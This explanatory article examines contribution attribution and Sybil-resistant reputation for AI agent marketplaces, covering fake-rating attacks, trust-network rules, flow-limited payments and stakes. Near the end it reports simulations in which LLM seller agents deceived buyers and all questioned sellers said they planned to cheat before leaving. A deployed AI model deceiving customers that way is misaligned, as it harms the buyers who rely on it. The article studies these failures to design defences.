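An exact Shapley value requires the value of every possible team. Three agents can form seven teams and ten agents can form 1,023, and a language model may give a different answer each time it runs. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) therefore estimates credit from the messages of a single run. A language model traces each part of the answer that earns points back to the messages it depends on. Software then finds the smallest groups of agents that could have supported that part and uses the Shapley rule to divide its points.

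In their example, agent B finds the key evidence and agent E uses it to write the answer. Three other agents supply background, reword the evidence and write a longer summary, but the answer doesn't depend on any of this. B and E each get half the credit, and the other three get none.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 50 medical questions with three agents:

| Method | Model calls per question | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values |
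|---|---|---|
| Score every possible team | 95.9 | 1 |
| Remove one agent at a time | 54.8 | 0.575 |
| Ask a model to judge the whole run | 13.7 | 0.479 |
| Trace the answer back through the messages | 13.7 | 0.814 |

Removing one agent at a time can make two agents appear useless when they supply the same information, because the team can manage without one as long as it has the other. Tracing messages did much better at the lowest cost, but the test favored it because the agents worked on separate parts of each question and didn't build on one another's answers. The researchers also excluded scoring items on which their judge gave inconsistent results.

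In four more complicated workflows, the researchers inserted false statements into each agent's output and measured how far the team's score fell. The agents with the most credit usually caused the largest falls. For medium and strong errors, the rank correlation between an agent's credit and the fall it caused averaged 0.87. But some agents that did little of the work could still ruin the result. A marketplace would want to identify such agents, but couldn't do so from their share of the credit.

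Other researchers use Shapley values to train teams. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) trained a group of four small-model agents that could each open only some of the source texts. After 20 training steps with Shapley shares, the group's recall, the fraction of relevant items it found, rose by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.5 to 4.1). *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) reports average improvements of 23.66% over single agents and 14.05% over other multi-agent systems on four sets of research questions. It compares whole systems, so these results don't isolate the effect of the credit rule.

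*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes predicting an agent's marginal contribution, minus the cost of running it, before deciding whether to call it. The prediction would draw partly on the agent's track record. In an open marketplace, an inflated reputation could therefore get an agent onto the team before anyone had measured its work.

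The experiments in which researchers set the number of agents also leave out the split described above. In a marketplace, owners decide how many identities to register, and they would have a reason to register more if credit depended on the number.

### Records labelled by the strength of the check

Chishti and colleagues propose AgentReputation, a framework that would keep different kinds of evidence separate instead of adding them up. Each completed check produces a record of the agent, the task, the method of checking and its strength, the outcome, the time, and any later dispute or penalty. The system sorts these records onto a separate card for each type of task, such as debugging or security audits. When a customer posts a job, software uses only the matching card and gives more weight to recent and strongly verified work.

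Separate cards alone wouldn't be enough. In the proposal's invented example, the experienced debugging agent later does ten security audits, which automated scanners check. If it passed all ten, the beta formula would give it 11/12, or 0.92, for security work. Human experts checked its rival's audits, yet the rival has only about 0.83. The strength labels are meant to prevent the debugging agent from winning because its checks were easier. A customer's software could reject it for lack of expert-reviewed work or ask it for a larger deposit.

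Chishti and colleagues report no working version, simulation or experimental test of AgentReputation. New agents would start with empty cards, and the proposal only lists possible remedies, such as demonstration tasks or low-risk trial jobs.

The seven fields also don't include the customer, unless the task description names one. If an owner bought an audit from its own agent and paid an independent expert to review it, the job would go onto the card as strong evidence.

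## Can a scoring rule make fake identities useless?

An independent expert's check doesn't show whether the customer was independent, so a scoring rule has to work even though some ratings may come from the seller's own accounts. Suppose four independent customers rate an agent 50, 60, 60 and 70 out of 100. The seller then adds ten ratings of 100, each from a different account.

| Scoring rule | Four real ratings | With ten fake ratings |
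|---|---|---|
| Mean | 60 | 88.6 |
| Mean, values limited to 0–100 | 60 | 88.6 |
| Mean, one rating per account | 60 | 88.6 |
| Mean without the top and bottom 15% of ratings | 60 | 93 |
| Median | 60 | 100 |
| Mean, one rating per principal | 60 | 68 |
| Median, one rating per principal | 60 | 60 |

The median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, does worst here because more than half of the ratings are fake. Dropping the extremes also backfires. With 14 ratings, the rule removes the two highest and the two lowest. This discards two real ratings and two fake ones, so eight of the remaining ten are fake.

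Both rules work better when fake ratings are a minority. With three fake ratings, the median would be 70, still within the range of the real ones, while the mean would be 77. With five, the median would be 100. Xiong and colleagues note that an attacker needs about half of the records to fully control a median. That share is easy to reach in the registries they studied, where most rated agents had feedback only from suspected Sybil identities.

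A limit on ratings per account doesn't change this result, because each fake account rated only once. It would stop the reviewer on Base who rated one agent 1,181 times, but that reviewer could have used 1,181 wallets instead. To be effective, a limit has to apply to principals. If the marketplace counts the ten fake accounts as one reviewer, the mean falls to (240 + 100) / 5 = 68 and the median returns to 60.

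### The proposed changes to ERC-8004

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registry's default summary use a median or trimmed mean, keep values within a fixed range and limit each reviewer's influence. In the example, none of these changes brings the score below 88.6.

They also want the summary to give more weight to scores backed by many distinct reviewers with evidence of a purchase. If the ten fake accounts have no such evidence, a rule that ignores unsupported ratings gives a score of 60. But if each fake account buys a one-cent call from the agent, the agent has 14 reviewers with evidence instead of four, and its inflated score looks more reliable than the real one did.

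Another recommendation is to make influence more expensive, for instance by weighting each rating by the amount paid. This can worsen inflation when the money returns to the payer. If the real customers paid $20 each and the fake accounts pay the agent $2,000 each, the payment-weighted score is 99.8.

The most helpful recommendation is to limit each principal's influence. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by funding source or verified identity and capping each group's contribution. They also suggest extending the ban on rating one's own agent from the owner's address to every wallet in the owner's funding cluster. In the example, the score is 68 if the marketplace discovers that the ten accounts belong together, and 60 if it also links them to the agent's owner. Xiong and colleagues have not built or tested these changes.

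### How can a marketplace tell principals apart?

Funding records are public on a blockchain, so a marketplace can group wallets without asking anyone for documents. But a common funder is uncertain evidence of a common owner, and grouping errors affect the score in both directions. If the owner funds the ten accounts from k sources that look unrelated, the mean becomes

(240 + 100k) / (4 + k).

Two sources give 73.3, four give 80 and ten give the original 88.6. But if the four real customers all withdrew their money from the same exchange, the rule might count them as one reviewer with an average of 60. The ten fake accounts would count as another with an average of 100, so the score would be 80, and the mistake about the real customers would help the dishonest owner.

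Verified identity is more reliable. The marketplace, or a company it trusts, checks a passport or business registration and counts all accounts of the same holder together. This reduces privacy, because whoever holds the documents can learn who hired which agent. If someone publishes the link between a name and a wallet, anyone can read that wallet's past and future transactions on the ledger. The check also excludes people without suitable documents, and it doesn't fully solve the problem, because one person can own several companies.

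Proof of personhood tries to establish only that each account belongs to a different human. A service might scan people's irises or have everyone attend meetings held at the same time, since nobody can be in two places at once. With suitable cryptography, a person can then prove to a marketplace that they haven't registered there before, without revealing their name. This is better for privacy than a passport check, although a service that scans irises must still handle very sensitive data.

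The method limits how many accounts one person can obtain alone, but the owner in the example could pay ten people to lend their credentials, and the mean would again be 88.6. It also works badly for companies that buy through agents, since a company isn't a person. In an agent marketplace, the credential would have to belong to the human behind the agent, so a person who honestly runs 50 buying agents would have only one vote for all of them.

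A cheaper option is to make each new account slightly inconvenient to create. The computer scientist Traupman mentions requiring some computation or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Neither suits agents well. A CAPTCHA is meant to block software, including the agents the marketplace wants as customers, and enough computation for a fraudster with ten accounts to notice would also burden honest newcomers.

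### Scores based on who trusts whom

Some scoring rules leave accounts anonymous and rate them by who trusts them. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina describe the best-known, EigenTrust, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it for file-sharing networks where some users passed on fake or damaged files, and one of their goals was to keep users anonymous. EigenTrust gives more weight to the opinions of trusted members, on the assumption that members who provide good files also give honest opinions of others.

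It works in three steps:

1. For each pair of members, subtract the number of unsatisfactory deals that member i had with member j from the number of satisfactory ones. Call the result s(i,j), and replace it with zero if it is negative.
2. Divide each result by the total for member i, so that everyone has exactly one unit of trust to distribute: c(i,j) = s(i,j) / (sum of i's results).
3. Pass trust along these links repeatedly until the scores stop changing.

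In each round, member j's new score is

t(j) = (1 − a) × [sum over all i of c(i,j) × t(i)] + a × p(j).

Here p spreads one unit of trust over a few *pre-trusted* members, such as the network's founders, and is zero for everyone else. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the share of trust that goes to these members in every round. If a member trusts nobody, its trust also goes to the pre-trusted members.

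The division in the second step prevents two accounts from gaining influence by reporting a million good deals with each other, but it also loses information. Suppose member B had 12 good and 2 bad deals with P, 10 good deals with X, and 1 good and 4 bad deals with A. The differences are 10, 10 and −3, so B gives half of its trust to P, half to X and none to A. B would also give no trust to a member it had never dealt with, so the rule treats a bad seller and a stranger alike.

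### What a ring of accounts can gain

Suppose P is pre-trusted and a is 0.2. P trusts A and B equally, and A trusts only P. X is an agent whose owner also runs nine helper accounts. X divides its trust equally among the helpers, and each helper trusts only X.

All trust starts with P. After one round, P has 0.2 and A and B have 0.4 each. In the second round, B passes half of its trust to X, less a fifth, so X gets 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.16. The scores go up and down before settling. The table gives the final scores for three versions of the network.

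| | Ring, but B trusts only P | No ring, B trusts P and X | Ring, B trusts P and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.556 | 0.510 | 0.385 |
| A | 0.222 | 0.204 | 0.154 |
| B | 0.222 | 0.204 | 0.154 |
| X | 0 | 0.082 | 0.171 |
| Nine helpers together | 0 | – | 0.137 |

Because trust starts with the pre-trusted member, P, and returns to it, all ten accounts in the ring score zero if nobody outside the ring trusts X, however much they praise one another. If every account instead started with an equal share and no trust returned to P, the ring would keep ten thirteenths of all trust, or 77%, because its trust would never leave the ring.

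The protection is much weaker once a single honest member trusts X. The ring then more than doubles X's score and lifts it above both A and B. Without the helpers, X would have passed B's trust on to other members or back to P, but the ring keeps that trust circulating. The ring as a whole ends up with (1 − a)/a times what B sends it per round, which is four times here.

Adding more helpers doesn't increase this total, so X would do just as well with one as with nine. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same two-account attack on personalised PageRank, a closely related method that comes from ranking web pages. A larger a would weaken the ring. With a = 0.5, for example, the ring would hold only as much as B sends it per round. But a larger a would also make honest members' scores depend more on the opinions of the few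 people at the centre.

In Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, EigenTrust reduced the number of bad downloads even when up to 70% of members belonged to a malicious group. This result is compatible with the example, since a rule can steer most downloads to honest members and still let a ring gain more than it deserves. The algorithm is also fast, and in a simulated network of 1,000 members the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds. But Kamvar and colleagues stress that no pre-trusted member must belong to the malicious group, and they leave open how best to choose these members.

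The ring profits because X's score counts trust again each time it comes back. A rule could instead measure how soon trust first reaches X, known as the hitting time, which X can't improve by sending trust around in circles. Liu, Parkes and Seuken report in *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils* that a global version of this rule resists manipulation better than PageRank, but that agents can still gain significantly from fake (Sybil) identities. They propose a version in which each participant computes its own scores for the others.

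### Why a rule can't treat all accounts alike

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric scoring rule is sybilproof, apart from trivial ones such as giving everyone the same score. A rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of links between accounts, so renaming an account doesn't change its score. Average ratings and buyer counts are both symmetric. The theorem applies to a network at one moment and doesn't cover how members respond over time.

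According to Stannat and colleagues, Cheng and Friedman distinguish two kinds of protection. A rule is *value-sybilproof* if creating fake accounts never gives any of the attacker's accounts a higher score than the attacker would have had without them. It is *rank-sybilproof* if none of the attacker's accounts can match or pass a member that ranked above the attacker before the fake accounts were created.

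The proof works by copying the entire network. Suppose X ranks below an honest agent A. X's owner creates a fake account for every member of the network and gives the fakes the same links to one another as the originals have. A symmetric rule can't distinguish A from its copy, so it gives both the same score. X's owner now controls an account that ranks as high as A, whatever formula the rule uses.

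Such a copy would be affordable on the open registries, at roughly $620 in fees for the feedback records plus the cost of the fake agents and wallets. A real owner would only need to copy one well-rated agent and its reviewers.

The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that starts from a particular participant, because that participant isn't interchangeable with its copy. If the importer computes its own scores, a fake importer's opinion of A's copy is irrelevant to those scores. EigenTrust isn't symmetric either, since it treats P differently, but that alone doesn't make a rule sybilproof. In the ring, X used its helpers to raise its score and overtake two members that had ranked above it.

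Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which asymmetric scoring rules based on paths or flows are sybilproof. The standard example is maximum flow, which Stannat and colleagues describe as both value- and rank-sybilproof.

### Trust as a flow

Trust can be pictured as water, and each link as a pipe with a limited capacity. The importer's score for a seller is the most that can flow from the importer to the seller through all the pipes at once. For example, the importer might trust A for up to 30 units and B for up to 20, while A trusts seller X for up to 10 and B trusts X for up to 5. Ten units can then reach X through A and five through B, so X scores 15.

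X's owner now creates ten accounts and connects them to X and to each other with links of a million units. X still scores 15, and none of the new accounts can score more, because every path to them from the importer must use the link from A to X or the one from B to X, which together carry only 15 units. These two links form a *cut*, a set of links that separates one side of a network from the other, and no flow across a cut can exceed its capacity. Only honest members can increase the capacity of this cut, however many links the owner adds on its own side.

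The cut is empty for a seller like Revenue Cell, whose only customers were its own 30 accounts. An independent buyer would have given it a score of zero despite its 6,039 calls.

The same principle can limit fake ratings. Suppose a buyer counts a rating only if one unit of trust can flow from the buyer to the reviewer, and each unit can support only one rating. The buyer's network includes the four real reviewers, one of whom mistakenly trusts one of the ten fake accounts for a single unit. Only one fake rating is counted, and the mean is 68. Without that mistake, it would be 60. These are the same scores as under a limit per principal, but the buyer didn't have to find out who owned the accounts. *AgentValve* cites an earlier online voting system that uses flows of this kind to limit the influence of votes.

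However, maximum flow limits each account's score without limiting the total across accounts. In the importer example, X and its ten companions can each score 15, for a total of 165. If the importer used the scores as spending limits and paid all 11 accounts in advance, it could lose 165 units to one principal whom honest members had trusted for 15. Stannat and colleagues therefore consider value- and rank-sybilproofness too weak for networks in which a score entitles its holder to something.

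### When members can spend their reputation

In some networks, members work for one another without pay and are owed help in return. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, studied rules that score members by how much they have contributed and consumed. Under such rules, a fake account is useful even if it doesn't raise the attacker's own score, because the attacker can use up its credit and then abandon it.

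They concluded that no such rule can be sybilproof if it meets four conditions:

- Members without any links don't affect the scores.
- From each participant's viewpoint, renaming the other members doesn't change the results.
- A single favourable report from a known member can raise a stranger's score.
- Nobody gains by misreporting their own transactions.

The argument again relies on swapping accounts. Suppose the importer knows J, and an honest newcomer K does some work for J. J reports this, so the importer gives K credit. J could instead have invented an account S and reported that S did the same work. The importer sees the same pattern of links in both cases, so it must give S the same credit as K. J can then use up S's credit and invent another account.

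Stannat and colleagues found a gap in this proof. The importer listens to J only because J has done real work for it, but the proof treats the attack as requiring no work. Once that work is counted, the four conditions no longer imply that the attacker can gain without limit per unit of work. Seuken and Parkes agreed with the correction. Stannat and colleagues then identified other properties that do make a rule vulnerable to unlimited gains.

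Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, examined how much one member's recommendation can count. In their example, a member called J has contributed ten units to another member and claims that three fake accounts each contributed ten units to J. Under a rule with strong transitive trust, each fake account can benefit from J's full reputation. Seuken and Parkes showed that every such rule allows the most serious attacks, in which the attacker's gain grows without limit relative to the work done. They found a rule with a weaker form of transitive trust that prevents these attacks, but any rule that gives recommendations some weight still leaves the attacker a limited gain.

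Their 2011 paper also offers a defence for cases where an attacker can create only a few accounts. The rule computes a member's score repeatedly, each time leaving out a different group of up to K members, and keeps the lowest result. With K = 10, the mean of the 14 ratings in the earlier example falls from 88.6 to 60, because the lowest result comes from leaving out all ten fake ones. But an honest agent with only four ratings would have no score, since the rule could leave out all four. Seuken and Parkes suggest the method for settings where a second account is cheap but further ones are expensive, for instance because each needs its own internet address. Blockchains don't meet this condition, because an eleventh wallet costs no more than a second.

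### Limiting payments instead of scores

*AgentValve*, a payment protocol whose designers built a prototype, applies the flow limit to money. It prevents several fake accounts from using the same trust at the same time. Each link in its network states how much money one agent is willing to risk on another, and a program on the blockchain enforces these amounts:

1. A buyer looks for one or more paths of trust to the seller that can together carry the price. This search takes place outside the blockchain.
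2. The contract checks the paths, pays the seller and reserves the amount on every link used. Nobody else can use the reserved trust in the meantime.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the reservation and adds a direct link from buyer to seller for the price paid. If the buyer complains, the reserved trust is gone for good. A neutral answer, or none before the deadline, releases the reservation without adding a link.

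If the units in the previous example are dollars, the importer could pay X and its ten companions at most $15 in total at any one time. After paying X $10, the importer could pay the 11 accounts only $5 more until it rates the first job. If the importer complains, it loses the $10, but A's and B's links now let through only $5.

In general, the money honest agents can lose at any moment is at most the total capacity of the links from honest to dishonest agents. The proof uses the cut argument again. Every payment from an honest buyer to a dishonest seller has to use capacity on at least one of these links, and the reservation ensures that no two payments use the same capacity. *AgentValve* doesn't assess whether a seller's work is good, so it limits the damage from an inflated reputation without measuring the inflation.

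A malicious buyer could also send payments along paths through honest agents and falsely complain each time, which would destroy trust between the honest agents on the way. The protocol therefore limits the length of a path, and a dishonest agent can get a link into the honest part of the network only by paying an honest seller and approving the work. With paths of at most ten links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most nine dollars of trust between them. The paper reports that its tests reach this kind of limit exactly, but its closing discussion also counts the disputed payments and gives a lower limit, which would be eight dollars here.

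### How well does AgentValve work in tests?

The researchers built a trust network from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. It had 1,055 agents and 1,628 links, and the median link had a capacity of about $12. They marked five parts of the network as dishonest and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. For each part, the amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the links leading into it. But the amount grew 10,000-fold under two simple rules that counted positive ratings or the value of approved deals.

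The first result confirms that the program behaves as proved. The second provides little evidence about real marketplaces, because the researchers had set both simple rules so that each added identity increased the permitted spending by the same amount.

A more informative test measured how many ordinary payments the protocol would allow. The researchers tried 100 payments of at most about $12 between agents that were connected by some path. *AgentValve* allowed 50 of them when it could use up to eight paths of at most ten links each, but only 13 when it was limited to one path of at most two links. Of the 50 payments refused under the looser limits, six would have been possible with more or longer paths, and the network didn't contain enough trust for the other 44.

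In an artificial network of 8,192 agents, it allowed all payments under the more generous limits. But every agent in that network trusted six others for substantial amounts, and a real market may not become that well connected.

The protocol also costs too much for very small jobs. A payment over a direct link costs between $0.04 and $0.21 in network fees on Ethereum, which is at least four times the price of a one-cent call. At the same gas prices, a payment over eight separate paths of eight links each would cost between $0.67 and $3.36. Most payments would probably use direct links, since 87% of the transfers in the Ethereum data were between parties that had dealt with each other before. Either fee would be easily affordable for a $20 translation.

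### What the protection costs newcomers

A new agent has no incoming trust, whether it is honest or not. This is deliberate, because any starting trust given to newcomers would also go to every fake account and whitewasher. An agent that registers again to escape a bad record gets 0.5 under the beta formula, but zero under EigenTrust or maximum flow.

*AgentValve* lets a new seller buy its first trust. The protocol assumes that a few agents, called TrustRoots, are honest. A TrustRoot can extend W dollars of trust to a newcomer that pays a nonrefundable fee of W dollars. To accept a first $20 job this way, the translator would have to pay $20, so it would earn nothing from that job. If the customer is satisfied, though, the same $20 of trust is available for the next job, and the customer adds a direct link to the translator.

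A cheat who pays the $20 fee, takes $20 from a customer and delivers nothing breaks even if the customer complains. If the customer doesn't notice the problem or respond by the deadline, the contract releases the reservation and the cheat can collect another $20. The guarantee applies only to the amount at risk at one moment, and *AgentValve* acknowledges that total losses over time can be higher. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to find mistakes but would also lock up trust that honest agents need. A malicious buyer could make this worse by repeatedly reserving trust and letting the deadline pass.

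The other weakness is that honest members can be wrong about whom to trust. In the example with 14 ratings, one mistaken link admitted one fake rating. In the small EigenTrust network, B's trust in X was enough to rank X above two honest members. With *AgentValve*, a deceived buyer who approves a $10 job adds a $10 link to X, raising the most that X and its companions can take at one time from $15 to $25.

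The buyer may not even have made a mistake. X could translate a $10 menu perfectly, earn the link, and later use it to take payment for a contract it never translates. Under flow limits, the owner must get each dollar of trust from an honest member, but can still earn that trust with good work and then abuse it.

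## When is it cheaper to earn a reputation than to fake it?

An owner who has earned trust with good work will keep working honestly only as long as that pays better than cheating. A newcomer faces a similar choice earlier, when deciding whether to earn a record or fake one.

For a seller with paying customers, an honest record costs nothing extra, because each job brings in both a profit and a rating. A newcomer may have to pay for its first ratings. Suppose a careful translation costs an agent's owner $8 in computing and human checking, but the agent is unknown and can attract customers only by charging $5. Earning 20 ratings then costs 20 × $3 = $60, and the owner has to find 20 customers. If the owner instead uses a second account to buy the agent's regular $20 service 20 times, a 5% commission comes to $20. Posting 20 ratings on Base costs about five cents, so faking them is much cheaper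 than earning them if nobody checks.

### How large a deposit has to be

A marketplace can make fabrication more expensive by taking a deposit from every seller and confiscating it from those it catches. Let G be what an owner gains from a fabricated record, D the deposit, and p the chance that the marketplace detects the fabrication and punishes it. Let L be the value of anything else the owner then loses, such as an identity with some real customers. If the owner keeps the gain either way, fabrication pays when G is greater than p × (D + L). The deposit therefore has to satisfy

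D > G / p − L.

Suppose a fabricated record is worth $200 to the translator's owner, the identity is worth $50, and the marketplace catches one fabricator in five. The deposit has to exceed 200 / 0.2 − 50 = $950. If the marketplace caught half of them, the deposit would only have to exceed $350.

Revenue Cell's operator had a deposit of $5. With a one-in-five chance of losing it, the expected cost would have been only $1.

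### Why markets distrust newcomers

The value of an old identity (L) depends partly on how buyers treat a new one. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) showed that if new identities are free, a community has to treat newcomers badly or its members will cheat and start again.

In their model, members of a large community meet in random pairs, and each member either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get one point each, and two cheaters get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets two points and the other loses one. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the members. Everyone can see each name's history, but anyone can take a new name.

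If names were permanent, members could punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round, and everyone would do best by cooperating. When new names are free, a member can cheat, collect two points and return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick solve this by making newcomers "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with every veteran, but the veteran cheats the newcomer with probability q.

To see how large q must be, suppose α is 0.1, so members stay for ten rounds on average:

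- A newcomer meets a veteran 90% of the time and loses two points whenever the veteran cheats. Its first round is worth 1 − 1.8q.
- A veteran meets a newcomer 10% of the time and gains an extra point by cheating. Its round is worth 1 + 0.1q.
- Starting again therefore costs 1.9q. A veteran who cheats another veteran gains one point now and has a 90% chance of still being there to pay this cost. Cheating stops being worthwhile when 0.9 × 1.9q is at least 1, so q must be at least 0.585.

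At that value, an honest newcomer's first round is worth about −0.05 points instead of 1. The newcomer recovers part of the loss later, when it can cheat newcomers itself. The average for all members falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), or 0.947. With α = 0.25, it would be 0.857, so distrust lowers the average more in a market with many newcomers.

A community could instead trust newcomers unless someone cheated in the previous round. But in a large community, someone cheats in almost every round, out of malice or by mistake, so newcomers would almost never be trusted. Friedman and Resnick proved that once such mistakes occur, no stable arrangement does significantly better than the dues.

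In an agent marketplace, an introductory discount can serve as dues. The discount costs the newcomer money, but that money goes to its customers. Friedman and Resnick found that this kind of transfer is more efficient than a slow start in which newcomers take part only in low-value exchanges, because that also prevents useful trade.

An entry fee would have the same effect as dues, but it can shut out poorer members. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, rich members feel the loss of money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. With α = 0.1, the fee would have to be about 1 / (0.9 × 0.01) = 111 points to stop a rich member from cheating for one extra point. A poor member can expect to earn only about ten points over its membership, so it wouldn't join.

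Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community. An intermediary would check the person's identity and sign the pseudonym without seeing it, much as someone can sign a page inside a sealed envelope through carbon paper. This would prevent whitewashing while keeping the person's activity private. But it would make mistakes more serious, because a member who lost a good reputation through a wrong verdict could return only under an ordinary pseudonym that others distrust.

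### Cashing in a good reputation

In Friedman and Resnick's model, the gain from cheating doesn't depend on the cheat's record. In a marketplace, a trusted agent gets more business and can therefore steal more. Gatta and colleagues built a model of this choice. An agent's reputation brings it business worth v per period, from which it earns an honest fee f per dollar. It could instead steal a share θ of the business, lose a stake equal to a share s, and pay K to start again. If other costs are ignored, cheating pays at once when

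(θ − f − s) × v > K.

Suppose v is $100, θ is 0.5, f is 0.05 and K is $10. Without a stake, the agent makes $35 more in that period by cheating than by working honestly: $50 stolen, minus the $5 fee it gives up and the $10 cost of starting again. The slashed share must exceed 0.35 to make cheating less profitable than honest work in that period. With only $20 of business, the agent wouldn't need a stake, because it could steal only $10, which is what starting again would cost. With $1,000 of business, the share would have to exceed 0.44.

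This calculation assumes that a cheat always loses its stake. If the marketplace caught only half of cheats, the agent with $100 of business would have to stake more than 70% of it, although it could steal only 50%.

An agent that expects to stay in business also considers its future fees. Let β be the value today of a dollar received next period. It is closer to 1 if customers arrive more often, because the agent then waits less time for its next fee. If reputation changes very slowly, each extra dollar of business per period is worth f / (1 − β) in present and future honest fees. The agent could also steal θ of that dollar once:

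- With β = 0.95, the honest fees are worth 0.05 / 0.05 = $1.00, compared with 50 cents from theft. A better reputation gives the agent more reason to behave.
- With β = 0.85, the fees are worth only 33 cents. A better reputation then makes cheating more tempting.

In the second case, an agent with $20 of business would lose about $6.70 in honest fees by cheating and gain nothing after paying to start again. An agent with $100 of business would lose $33 in fees but gain $40. These gains exclude what the agent would earn under its new identity. The more reputable agent would therefore cheat, while the less reputable one would stay honest.

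Gatta and colleagues also found that cheating is more attractive if the agent can keep its identity and part of its reputation than if it must start again from almost nothing. In their numerical examples, forcing a restart generally reduced the number of situations in which cheating was the best choice.

Stakes can also give honest agents less reason to invest in quality, because money locked in a stake can't earn interest elsewhere, which makes additional business less profitable. In the model, raising the required stake never increases an honest agent's effort and can reduce it. A higher reputation level can also reduce effort, because there is less to gain from improving the score further, while a longer track record can increase it. Gatta and colleagues recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating, and suggest paying interest on it.

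Gatta and colleagues' model does not include fake ratings, so their effect here is an inference, not a proven result. Part of K is the cost of rebuilding a reputation, and fake ratings lower that cost. If K fell from $10 to almost nothing, the slashed share needed in the first example would rise from 0.35 to 0.45. If fake ratings could also restore the full $100 of business immediately, an agent without a stake could steal $50 every period instead of earning $5, and the risk of losing future fees would no longer deter it.

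The numbers in the model are assumptions, and nobody has measured θ or K in an agent marketplace. Both depend partly on the marketplace's design. Escrow, for example, reduces θ because a seller can't take the money before an evaluator approves the work.

### Buying someone else's reputation

An owner can also avoid starting again by buying an established identity. An ERC-8004 agent keeps its feedback when its ownership changes, but the new owner can replace the program behind it, so the old ratings may be for work by a different model.

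RNWY's *Can AI Agents Fake Identity?* (2026) describes "reputation laundering", in which a seller builds an honest record and sells it to a buyer who uses it to deceive customers. It cites ERC-7857, a standard for selling agents together with their training data, and the trading of agents on Virtuals, but it doesn't document any sale in which a buyer misused an agent's reputation. Transfers on the ledger aren't evidence of sales, because an owner can move an agent between their own wallets. Nookplot's bulk transfers, for instance, may have gone to its own users.

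RNWY sells identities that owners can't transfer to another wallet, but an owner can still sell one by handing over the key to the wallet. The buyer then controls the identity and its record without any visible transfer and, contrary to RNWY's argument, doesn't have to start from zero. The buyer would have to trust the seller not to keep a copy of the key, which should at least make such sales riskier. RNWY acknowledges that owners could also rent out their identities.

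Allowing owners to sell their reputations can also give them a reason to behave well until they leave the market, as in a model by the economist Tadelis that Friedman and Resnick cite. An owner who plans to leave and can't sell has little reason to protect a reputation that will soon be worthless. All the simulated sellers that Lei and colleagues questioned said they planned to cheat before leaving.

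An honest buyer then gets the reputation only if they will pay more than a cheat. In the earlier example with $100 of business, a buyer who intends to cheat could steal $50. For an honest buyer, the fees would be worth $100 if β is 0.95 but only $33 if β is 0.85, so the cheat could outbid them in the second case. A marketplace could reduce this risk by showing ratings from before and after a transfer separately, but that would also lower the price an honest owner could get for the name.

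### An experiment with staked claims

A stake can also back a single claim about a product instead of a seller's general conduct. Mehta, Nichols and colleagues tested this with 250 people in *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, presented at ICIS 2025, an information systems conference. A working paper, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), appears to describe the same experiment in more detail.

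The participants acted as buyers in a seven-round game against automated sellers. In each round, a buyer saw seven products, all advertised as high quality, and could buy up to three. Half of the participants saw only prices, brand names and ratings. The other half also saw whether the seller had backed the claim with a stake, called a truth warrant. If a warranted product turned out to be low quality, the buyer could pay a small fee to challenge the claim and receive the stake. Sellers could change their brand name for free after each round to escape bad ratings.

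The stake was 8, and it allowed the seller to charge 12 instead of 10:

| What the seller delivers | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, no stake | 10 − 6 = 4 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| High quality, with stake | 12 − 6 = 6 | 14 − 12 = 2 |
| Low quality, no stake | 10 − 2 = 8 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Low quality, with stake, after a challenge | 12 − 2 − 8 = 2 | 6 − 12 + 8 = 2, minus the fee |

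The working paper recommends a stake larger than the profit from cheating (the price minus the cost of the low-quality product) divided by the chance of a successful challenge, so that a cheat loses money on average. In the game, that profit was 12 − 2 = 10, so the stake of 8 was below the recommended level, but it only had to make cheating less profitable than honesty. A seller with a stake saves 4 by delivering low quality, so a stake of 8 is enough if more than half of the false claims are successfully challenged.

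Cheating without a stake still brought the highest profit per sale. Voluntary stakes therefore work only if enough buyers avoid products without them.

In the working paper's analysis, having a stake was associated with 0.31 more units sold per product per round, and each extra point of a seller's net rating with 0.16 more. The paper's conclusion that stakes are nearly twice as effective as reputation is based on comparing a stake with a single extra positive rating. Two extra positive ratings would have about the same effect as a stake. Sellers with a stake also made their first sale about 3.3 rounds earlier, which suggests that stakes may help newcomers.

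Mehta and colleagues report that staked claims limited deception, although their abstract gives no figures. The effect on honest sellers is less clear. According to the working paper, stakes didn't affect honest sellers' profits, but Lei and colleagues write that stakes raised them in the conference study.

Lei and colleagues then tried similar stakes in their simulation, with GPT-4o agents as both buyers and sellers. Deceptive sales fell from about 46 to 14 per run, or from 13% to 3% of all sales, and both buyers and sellers earned more. Stakes made little difference in separate runs in which sellers received messages about a price war. There were 8.0 deceptive sales with stakes and 9.8 without, and with so few runs, that gap could easily be due to chance.

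Neither study tested fake ratings. In the working paper's game, the software rated each purchase truthfully, and in the simulation the buyers were independent of the sellers. Under a rule that relies on complaints, self-dealing would go unpunished unless the marketplace or another outsider could bring the case, because the owner's second account would never complain.

### Who decides when a seller loses its deposit?

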